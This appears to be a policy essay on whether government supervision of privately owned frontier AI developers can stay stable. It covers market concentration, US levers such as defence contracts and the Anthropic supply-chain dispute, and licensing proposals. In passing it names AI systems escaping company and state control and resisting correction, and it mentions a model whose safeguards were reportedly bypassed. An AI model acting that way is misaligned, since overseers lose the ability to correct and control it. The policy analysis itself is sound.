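# The stability of state-supervised control of frontier AI

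## Concentrated AI, state supervision and what stability means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and other data and can then write, reason, produce software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, with xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies close behind. Many writers expect governments to leave these companies privately owned but supervise them, as governments have long supervised electricity, telephone and nuclear companies. It is much less clear whether that arrangement would last.

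Control over frontier AI is concentrated when one or a few organisations decide how to build the most capable systems and what people may do with them. This matters a great deal if AI progress is transformative, meaning large enough to change the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution, possibly within years. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that if AI comes to do any cognitive work a person can do, the market for it becomes the whole economy, and whoever controls the leading systems gains political as well as commercial power. They also consider the opposite view. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that generative AI would add only 0.07% a year to growth over a decade. If he is right, market concentration in AI will have little economic importance, and supervising it will be a minor problem.

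State supervision means that private firms own and run the business while a government holds a continuing legal power to inspect what they do, attach conditions to it or block it. A single lawsuit or a one-off bargain with a minister doesn't qualify, because it may change a company's conduct but doesn't provide ongoing oversight.

### From promises to ownership

Governments can stand at very different distances from an AI company. In order of increasing control, the main arrangements are these:

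- Under voluntary promises, companies publish safety commitments of their own and can withdraw them when they like.
- Disclosure rules oblige a developer to tell the government certain things, such as when it plans a very large training run or what its safety tests found, but leave the decisions with the developer.
- Under licensing with power to block, a developer needs a regulator's permission to train or release a system, and the regulator can refuse.
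- Utility-style control adds rules on price and access, so that a regulator settles what the company may charge and whom it must serve.
- With a state shareholding, the government owns part of the company and has an owner's claim on its profits and usually a vote, while private investors hold the rest.
- Under state ownership, the government owns the developer outright or builds the systems itself.

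State supervision is in the middle of this range. Promises fall below it because the government has no legal power to enforce them, and full state ownership is above it because no private firm is left to supervise. Disclosure rules are at the lower edge and count as supervision only if officials can check what firms disclose.

One arrangement can develop into another. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a path that starts with notice to the government before any training run above 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Risk assessments come next, and in the last step regulators approve a run before it starts and the finished model before its release. Arrangements can also coexist. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want publicly owned data centres and models to operate alongside private ones,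 with public-utility rules for the private companies.

### The test of stability

An arrangement is stable if no party able to overturn it would gain by doing so, and if it recovers from ordinary shocks.

The parties include the state, the supervised companies, their rivals at home and abroad and, if they become capable enough, the AI systems themselves. Whether a party threatens the arrangement depends on whether it has the means to overturn it and whether it would be better off afterwards. A government can nearly always seize a company inside its borders, but it is deterred by what it would lose, such as the engineers who would resign. A small start-up may have good reason to want a licensing regime gone but no way to remove it. Transformative progress endangers this balance because it can change both means and motives at once, within a few years.

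Ordinary shocks are events that any long-lived regulated industry has to expect, such as an accident, a bankruptcy, a theft of secrets or a change of government. Suppose a developer's model does serious harm. The regulator suspends the company's licence, investigators find the fault, and the company resumes work under stricter rules. The arrangement has then recovered, even if the stricter rules are a step up the range, say from disclosure to licensing, and even if a competitor has taken the lead in the meantime. If ministers had instead seized the company permanently, the arrangement would have ended.

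Belfield also uses the term "stable state", but more narrowly, to mean that a government knows of the frontier training runs on its territory and has satisfied itself that they are safe and secure. A government could reach that condition and lose it a year later.

A supervised arrangement can end in four ways. First, the state can take over, either by buying or seizing the developer or through soft nationalization, in which government control grows through many separate powers, without any transfer of ownership, until the managers no longer decide anything important. Second, the company can escape its supervisor's reach or capture the supervisor, so that the regulator serves the firm it regulates. Capture is hard to see from outside because the licences and inspections may carry on as before. Third, outsiders can make the supervised group irrelevant. A licence controls very little if a foreign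 laboratory can do what the licensed companies do, or if anyone can do it by downloading an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its trained parameters). Fourth, the AI systems may escape the control of both company and state, pursuing ends that neither chose and resisting correction.

A lasting arrangement is not necessarily a good one. From 1784 to 1858 a private corporation, the East India Company, governed much of India under the supervision of a Board of Control in London. Parliament renewed the company's charter every twenty years or so. The arrangement survived wars and scandals because the ministers and shareholders who could end it mostly benefited from it. The company's Indian subjects, who paid its taxes and lived under its salt and opium monopolies, had no say. The British state took over only in response to the rebellion of 1857. A supervised AI industry could last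 for similar reasons, even if the people it harms have no say in the arrangement.

### Why so few companies reach the frontier

A developer pays first to train an AI model and then to serve it to users. Training runs thousands of specialised chips for months, adjusting the model until it performs well, and the developer pays for all of this before it has any customers. Once the model is in service, each answer uses a little more computing time and electricity.

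Training keeps getting more expensive partly because companies can roughly predict what they will gain from a larger run, which helps them justify very large investments. These predictions rest on "scaling laws", the regular relations researchers have found between the computing power used in training and the resulting performance. Korinek and Vipra report that leading laboratories increased the computing power used to train their frontier models by a factor of 4.1 a year over some fifteen years, and their spending on it by a factor of about 3.1 a year. One estimate they cite puts the computing cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, trained in 2023, at $130 million. If spending kept growing about 3.1-fold a year, a comparable frontier run in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion, excluding salaries and preliminary trial runs.

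Belfield extrapolated the trend to 2030. He wrote that a training run might then need tens of millions of advanced chips, five gigawatts of power and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which would put it beyond the reach of every university and start-up and nearly every established company. He concluded that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest firms in the world. He says his proposals would be much weaker if scaling laws fail or better algorithms make such large runs unnecessary. The trend also has an economic limit because, as Korinek and Vipra note, no industry's spending can grow faster than the whole economy for ever.

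Money is also not enough without chips, and very few companies supply them. Korinek and Vipra cite a bank's February 2024 estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Skilled engineers prefer employers with the most computing power, so a company short of chips will tend to be short of talent too.

Even so, newcomers have entered the market. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three on a public leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough money. Few people have Musk's resources, but his entry suggests that in 2024 the barrier was mostly capital rather than the incumbents' secret knowledge.

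### Natural monopoly and its cost test

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more firms. Economists have an exact test for it, which they owe to William Baumol. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing a total output Q. The market is a natural monopoly if, for every way of dividing Q into two parts Q₁ and Q₂,

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, illustrate natural monopoly with a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls in the world. A second factory would be wasteful. It would also be a poor investment, because competition between the two owners would drive the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither would recover the cost of building its factory.

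The simplest description of a frontier developer's costs has the same structure. Let training a model cost F and each unit of service cost c. One company supplying the whole market of Q units spends F + cQ. Two companies must each train a model, so together they spend 2F + cQ, which is F more than one company would spend, however they divide the customers.

How much duplicated training matters depends on training's share of total costs. If training makes up nine-tenths of a single firm's costs, a second firm nearly doubles the industry's spending; if it makes up one-tenth, a second firm adds about 10%. Baumol's test also takes the product as given. That assumption fits two railways that do the same job between the same towns, but two laboratories that each train a model are also trying out different ideas, and customers get the better result. Applied in this simple way, the test counts the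 second laboratory's whole training bill as waste.

### How many companies free entry can support

That one company would be cheapest does not mean that only one will survive. A small model shows the difference.

Suppose buyers spend a total of S a year on AI services, and each of n identical developers must pay a fixed cost of F a year to stay at the frontier. Each developer chooses how much service to offer, knowing that offering more will lower the price. They all therefore hold back somewhat, and the price settles at n/(n − 1) times the cost of serving. After paying for serving, each developer keeps a fraction 1/n of the price. Each sells S/n, so it earns S/n² towards its fixed cost. New developers enter as long as S/n² is at least F, so the number that can survive is about √(S/F), rounded down.

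For illustration, if S is $200 billion and F is $10 billion, then S/F is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the market supports four companies. Each earns $12.5 billion before paying its fixed cost of $10 billion. With a fifth company, each would earn only $8 billion and lose money, so the fifth stays out.

On the same figures, this market is a natural monopoly by Baumol's cost test, even though it has four companies. Serving costs are $150 billion and the four companies' fixed costs are $40 billion, for a total of $190 billion. One company could provide the same service for $160 billion.

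If buyers' spending and fixed costs both quadruple, to $800 billion and $40 billion, the ratio is still 20 and there is still room for four companies. There would be room for eight if only spending had quadrupled, and for two if only the fixed cost had. AI developers choose how much to spend on training, and a bigger market makes it more rewarding to have the best model. They therefore spend more on training as the market grows, so fixed costs rise along with buyers' spending. An AI industry could grow many times over without making room for another frontier developer.

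The result rests on strong assumptions:

- The products are identical, and all companies have the same costs.
- Buyers spend the same total whatever the price. (This cannot hold for a lone monopolist, who could then raise the price without limit.)
- Chips and electricity are available to everyone at a constant cost.
- Users gain nothing from choosing the same company as other users.
- Companies must cover their costs each year and cannot live on investors' money.
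- Companies compete on quantity, not on price.

The result depends most on the last assumption. If companies with identical products undercut one another, the price falls to the cost of answering requests, nobody recovers the cost of training, and eventually only one company is left. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought that AI in late 2024 looked close to it, with prices that barely covered the cost of answering requests. Investors covered the rest. If price competition is still that fierce when they want their money back, the market may not support four companies. Differences between products make it easier for several companies to survive, since a customer who prefers one company's model for writing software will not leave over a small discount.

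Real figures allow a rough check. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. Dividing that by the $130 million cost of Gemini Ultra's training run gives a ratio of 23, which again supports four companies, the same number that Korinek and Vipra listed as leading laboratories in November 2024. The match is partly luck, because the $130 million leaves out most of the cost of running a laboratory, and plenty of companies beyond the four were spending heavily at a loss. The market, training costs and the capital behind them have all grown since. OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024, and by 2026 Goldstein and Salib described AI companies' valuations as having passed half a trillion dollars.

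### Who has held the lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no model since has held it for nearly as long. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models took the top place and kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

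Those 17 changes were between models, and the new leader often came from the same company as the old one. In a later table from Epoch AI, which gives the developer and release date of each record-holding model, the lead passed from one company to another nine times over the same period, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The release dates also show that the three companies led for unequal lengths of time.

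| Developer | Days in the lead, 29 February 2024 to 9 June 2026 | Best score as of 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 670 | 161.7 |
| Anthropic | about 125 | 162.5 |
| Google DeepMind | about 40 | 157.1 |
| Moonshot | 0 | 157.3 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 156.4 |
| xAI | 0 | 156.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 155.2 |
| Meta | 0 | 155.2 |

The lead can fairly be called contested, but OpenAI held it about four-fifths of the time. OpenAI lost the lead five times and regained it within three months after each of the first four losses, twice in under four weeks.

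The companies are closer together on the scores in the right-hand column. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the seven points between Anthropic and Meta amount to roughly half a year of progress. Eight companies were within that range. The best open-weight models were also close, trailing the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

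Epoch's index counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds tests. One edition puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and a later one puts it 0.8 points behind, so whether the lead changed in June 2026 depends on the edition. The index also doesn't score models that companies keep for their own use, so it could miss a large lead.

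Falling prices are consistent with competition. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) presents an OECD index in which the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Prices would have fallen somewhat even without competition, because better chips and methods lower costs and a monopolist passes on part of its savings. But the drop is still hard to reconcile with a company that can charge what it likes.

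### The dispute over monopoly

Korinek and Vipra revised their account of the AI market as competition grew. Their first version, which the Brookings Institution published as *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, described economies of scale and scope and listed shortages of talent, data and computing power among the forces that "point towards natural monopoly". At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, both selling OpenAI's models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra described competition as fierce. In the version that the journal *Economic Policy* published in 2025, they still expected economies of scale and scope to pull the market towards greater concentration.

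The most direct denial comes from a philosopher and a law professor, Goldstein and Salib. They accept that only three or four companies work at the frontier and that getting there takes enormous sums. But they argue that matching the best model six months after its release costs a fraction of the original outlay, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed when it caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They conclude that the leader can never charge much for long and that high training costs do not keep competitors out. They also argue that utility-style price controls would do particular harm, because companies fund innovation in the hope of temporary market power.

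The economist Brad DeLong, in *Monopoly Profits, AI Arms Races, & the Mirage of Silicon Valley Platform-Oligopoly Disruption* (2025), expects users to gain enormously from AI and doubts that it will produce new Googles and Facebooks. He does not apply the cost test, so he does not directly deny that AI is a natural monopoly, but he describes a future with several entrenched giants rather than one. Carl Shapiro cautioned more generally in 2019 that high concentration is not a reliable measure of market power, since firms may have won their customers by being efficient. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, applies this point to AI.

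Much of the disagreement is about user data. If every conversation with customers makes a model better, the company with the most customers improves fastest and attracts still more of them. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, a theoretical paper from 2026, models this effect using the ratio of how strongly data from use improves the model to how quickly the data go stale. When the ratio exceeds a certain threshold, the advantage compounds and one firm comes to dominate the industry. The paper claims that newer training methods push AI over this threshold. Goldstein and Salib believe these methods have the opposite effect. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, and this requires good practice environments more than millions of users. A working paper from the Mercatus Center, *Is Data Really a Barrier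 to Entry?*, adds that developers can obtain training data freely or buy it.

The evidence so far supports the sceptics. OpenAI had far more users than anyone else in 2024 and still lost the lead twice that year. An effect strong enough to produce a monopoly should have prevented this, though a weaker one might help explain why OpenAI kept regaining the lead.

Goldstein and Salib's case has a gap when applied to control rather than price. A customer who wants cheap help with a spreadsheet loses little by using a six-month-old model, but a government worried about cyberattacks or the military balance may care about a six-month lead, which would matter more if progress were transformative. Cheap imitation limits what the leaders can charge but does much less to spread the power that comes from being ahead. They also set aside the markets for chips and cloud computing, where concentration is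 a separate problem.

The evidence to mid-2026 therefore shows a small group of competing companies, not a monopoly. Three companies have traded the lead, one of them has held it most of the time, and several more follow within months. The cost of training keeps the group small, and the group would shrink if that cost began to exceed what customers spend. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, so a single government could in principle supervise all the leading companies, and could suspend one without losing the others.

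## How governments gain a hold on AI companies

No American law gives the federal government general power to license frontier developers or stop them from releasing a model. The government has still gained a good deal of influence over them, partly as a customer and partly through laws that Congress wrote with other industries in mind.

### The argument for soft nationalization

The argument that governments will go on extending their control rests on four premises:

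- The most capable AI systems matter to national security, for example because they can find ways into an enemy's computer networks.
- Private companies hold those systems.
- A state does not let anyone else on its territory hold that sort of power on terms of their own choosing.
- Controlling parts of what a company does gets a government most of what it wants, at far lower cost than owning the company.

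If all four are true, soft nationalization is more likely than an outright takeover.

Evidence that frontier AI matters to national security grew in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. There is little dispute that private companies build the leading models, since three of them have held the lead since early 2024.

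States may well tolerate powerful AI in private hands. Governments have bought warplanes and missiles from private manufacturers for generations. They usually insist on deciding how to use the weapons, which is a narrower demand than controlling the manufacturer. Thayer (2026) defends the narrower demand in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may turn down the government's business, but objects to letting a supplier the armed forces depend on control lawful military uses. How much further a government goes probably depends on whether it can buy elsewhere. A government with three or four good suppliers can drop a difficult one, but it has a much stronger reason to take over a supplier it cannot replace.

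Buying a frontier AI company would be expensive. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. A government that bought the company would also need its researchers to stay. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory, imagines officials forcing a developer to strip the safety limits from its model. A few senior researchers resign, the remaining teams slow down, and investors start to worry that the state will requisition what they paid for. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

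This is a thought experiment, and many people would stay for the money. But it has some support, because Meta hired top researchers on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still trails the leading companies. The thought experiment also counts against partial control, since the damage in it begins well before the state owns anything.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more dramatic prediction in *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He compared it to the Manhattan Project. He allowed that companies might join through contracts or a joint venture and remain formally private, so his prediction was closer to soft nationalization than the comparison suggests. It differed mainly in that he expected the leading companies to combine their work. At the end of 2026 they were still competing,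 although his deadline had not passed.

The prediction of soft nationalization, also made in 2024, has proved more accurate so far. Officials have gained influence over the companies since then, and the companies remain private. However, the prediction is easy to satisfy, because almost anything a government does to an AI company can count as a step toward soft nationalization. The accompanying assumption that Washington would avoid holding back American developers while they were racing China has held up less well. In 2026 the government shut one of the three leading developers out of military contracts and temporarily restricted access to one of its models.

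### Powers that Washington already has

The simplest power a government has over an AI company is that of a customer. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), ordered his department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. The clause binds only companies that sign it, and only for what they sell to the department. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the administration's AI Action Plan, criticised the clause in an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026). He said that defence contracts don't normally contain such a term, and that in practice the administration would decide what was lawful until a court stopped it.

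The Defense Production Act of 1950 can bind companies without their consent. It lets the US government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and collect information about an industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to order developers of powerful models to report their safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The Act works best when the government wants more of something a factory already makes, such as steel or medical masks. As jhallard points out, it is unclear whether officials can use it to make a company produce something new. A model without its safety limits might well be a new product, because the developer would have to retrain it and nobody can specify in advance exactly how it should behave.

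Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The United States has used them to restrict sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped that rule four months later. Export controls affect where a developer can build data centres and whom it can serve, but they don't give officials a say over what it trains at home. They also generally exempt anything already published, including open-weight models.

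Security review comes closest to ordinary supervision. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release for secret testing. The Cairo Review notes that the order rejects any requirement for a licence or prior approval, but that several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access. If a company takes part because it fears losing contracts or permits, its participation is not voluntary in practice, even though the law doesn't require it.

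The case of Fable 5, a version of Mythos that Anthropic built for the public, shows how unsettled governments' authority over AI companies is. Officials temporarily restricted access to it because they believed someone had bypassed its safeguards, apparently after a warning from Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. It remained unclear who was entitled to decide, and *The Cairo Review* concludes that the agencies and companies involved improvised. The state did intervene, but the episode doesn't establish a continuing legal power to do so.

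### Anthropic and the Department of War

The longest test of these powers began with a contract with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. Officials under both Biden and Trump accepted those limits, which is some evidence that states can tolerate them.

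In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two it considered essential. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law.

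On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to change its mind. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential.

Anthropic refused. In a social media post on 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The State Department, the Treasury and several other agencies began dropping Claude within days. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive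 that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court on 9 March. One law, Section 3252, lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the measures later that month and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that Anthropic could not access or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable model. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to order defence contractors to stop all business with the company.

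The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers risks from "any person". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Because of the "any person" wording, the majority decided that a supplier need not intend harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it was enough that the model might refuse to cooperate during an operation, and the judges cited an earlier occasion when Claude had refused requests at another agency. The dissenting judge thought that the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

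The judges also disagreed about the motive for the designation. Judge Lin saw it as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals court attributed it to the company's refusal to accept a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Both rulings remain in force because they concern different laws. The department can therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts, but it can't make contractors cut their other ties with the company.

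The appeals court's reading lets officials use a FASCSA designation against any American supplier whose terms of use get in the way of a military operation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that agencies have traditionally associated this power with hostile or compromised suppliers.

The full appeals court may yet change that. Anthropic asked it on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

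The department has not got what it originally wanted. *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reported that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for war. Other parts of the government had meanwhile sought Anthropic's help with Mythos. Anthropic had told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, yet it raised $81.3 billion from investors in its November listing. The government could hurt Anthropic but not force it to give way, at least while a court was blocking the broadest measures.

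### Buying shares and paying for property

A government can also buy a stake in a company. In August 2025, the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of promised public funding into a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

In June 2026 Trump said he wanted to discuss similar stakes in AI companies and would invite 12 or 15 executives to talk about "giving back something to the public". The *Financial Times* reported in July that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of the company. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), which collects this coverage, describes the offer as a payment to avoid political attacks.

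A stake like the American government's in Intel would bring in money but little control. A licensing authority that owned no shares could have far more influence over what OpenAI builds, even though shareholding is much further along the range from promises to ownership. Special voting rights can matter more than the size of a stake. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A stake also gives the government a reason to regulate the company leniently, because strict rules could reduce the value of the government's shares.

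Taking a company without its consent is much harder. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. A president also needs legal authority to seize property. In 1952 Harry Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

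These limits make partial control attractive. Courts seldom order compensation for a rule that merely lowers the value of a business, so a government can usually gain influence over an AI company more cheaply by regulating it than by buying it. Regulation also has constitutional limits, as Judge Lin's ruling on free speech and fair process shows. Congress could pass a law to remove the obstacle that stopped Truman, but the government would still have to compensate the owners of any company it took over.

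### Rules in Europe, the American states and China

The European Union has gone further than Washington in writing supervision into law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The leading companies are American, and the Commission can't stop them training or selling models in the United States, so its hold over them depends on how much they value European customers. The Act also exempts military uses.

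California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law requires disclosure but does not amount to supervision, because the state has no routine power to inspect a company's systems or stop a release.

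New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Whether the law amounts to supervision will depend on how thoroughly that office can check what companies tell it.

In China, private AI companies already work under close state direction. Before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials can also direct companies through cybersecurity reviews, control over computing resources, partnerships with state-owned firms and Communist Party channels. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little need to seize companies it can already direct. Beijing would also have a lot to lose by seizing them, since Chinese laboratories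 depend on engineers who want good pay, access to international research and room to experiment.

The table sorts these arrangements by what officials can legally do, leaving aside informal pressure.

| Arrangement | Can officials inspect? | Can they block? | State supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, in the European market | Yes |
| China's registration and security rules | Yes | Yes, for public services | Yes |
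| California's SB 53 | No routine inspection | No | No, only disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Depends on the new office | No | Borderline |
| US 30-day model review | Only if the developer agrees | No | No, only a promise |
| US exclusion from defence contracts | No | Only in defence contracts | No, except over military sales |

The US government has shown that it can disrupt a leading developer's business at short notice. Yet a developer that sells nothing to the military and declines the 30-day review can train and release a frontier model without seeking federal approval.

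## Proposed forms of a supervised AI market

Some proposals would make developers seek that approval, while others would change who owns the developers or what they may charge. The proposals follow five designs: government licensing, licensed private auditors, public-utility rules, companies with shareholders around the world, and public ownership. Congress may soon consider some of them. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and that their leaders support a bill on AI, although the White House may resist it.

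### Licensing with a power to block

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for a federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles, which HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises in some detail:

1. Risk assessment. A developer must assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and not only before selling it. It must disclose serious incidents to the public but may show sensitive material to evaluators or regulators alone.
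2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If they find an unacceptable risk, the government may block the model's release, training or internal use through a defined procedure.
3. Embedded evaluators. Outside assessors work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, much as government examiners work inside large banks.
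4. A waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer may not use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety research would probably be exempt.
5. Pacing. An agency sets capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs at each one. It can block a model that passes a threshold without them, even if the model poses no imminent danger.

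The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Amodei would assign this pacing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department.

The power to block addresses a criticism of Amodei's earlier plan. In September he had proposed embedded evaluators who could investigate and publish but not stop anything. Julie Andersen Hill, a scholar of bank supervision, objected that bank examiners can order a bank to drop a line of business, limit its growth or, in extreme cases, close. Her remarks appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Under the November outline, a government agency could act on the evaluators' findings.

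Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports the principles but doubts that they are effective yet. He says a company could mislead its regulator with a risk report that technically met the rules. He adds that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

The five principles do not restrict ownership, prices or profits. Amodei expects a law to outlast promises because it would bind every American developer, so none would lose business by being careful. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that the public is endangered if even one company retreats from its voluntary commitments. He also wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, to preserve the American lead and give companies time to be careful. Anthropic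 plans to try its own wait of only 14 days.

Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than Amodei's essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but said on social media that Anthropic had backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams (2026), the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if the model threatened imminent catastrophe. That is much narrower than the fifth principle.

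OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

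They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over N positions is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one-eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight words. Lower scores are better. Developers can calculate perplexity with little computation, but the results are comparable only if they use the same text and divide it the same way. Perplexity is also an incomplete guide to danger, because practice on particular tasks can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

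Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI had been more specific about institutions in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint in which OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI and a federal law that would adopt the main state rules and then override the states. Amodei instead wants a federal minimum that states can exceed.

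### Private auditors licensed by the state

Dean Ball, the AI Action Plan drafter who criticised the military's "any lawful use" clause, proposed a lighter design in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private organisations to write safety standards and audit developers against them. Developers could choose whether to take part. Those that passed would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had acted recklessly or deceitfully. The commission could revoke a negligent auditor's licence.

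California's SB 813, a bill from the same year, had a similar structure. Under its early text, the state's attorney general would have chosen the private bodies, and certification by one of them would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage.

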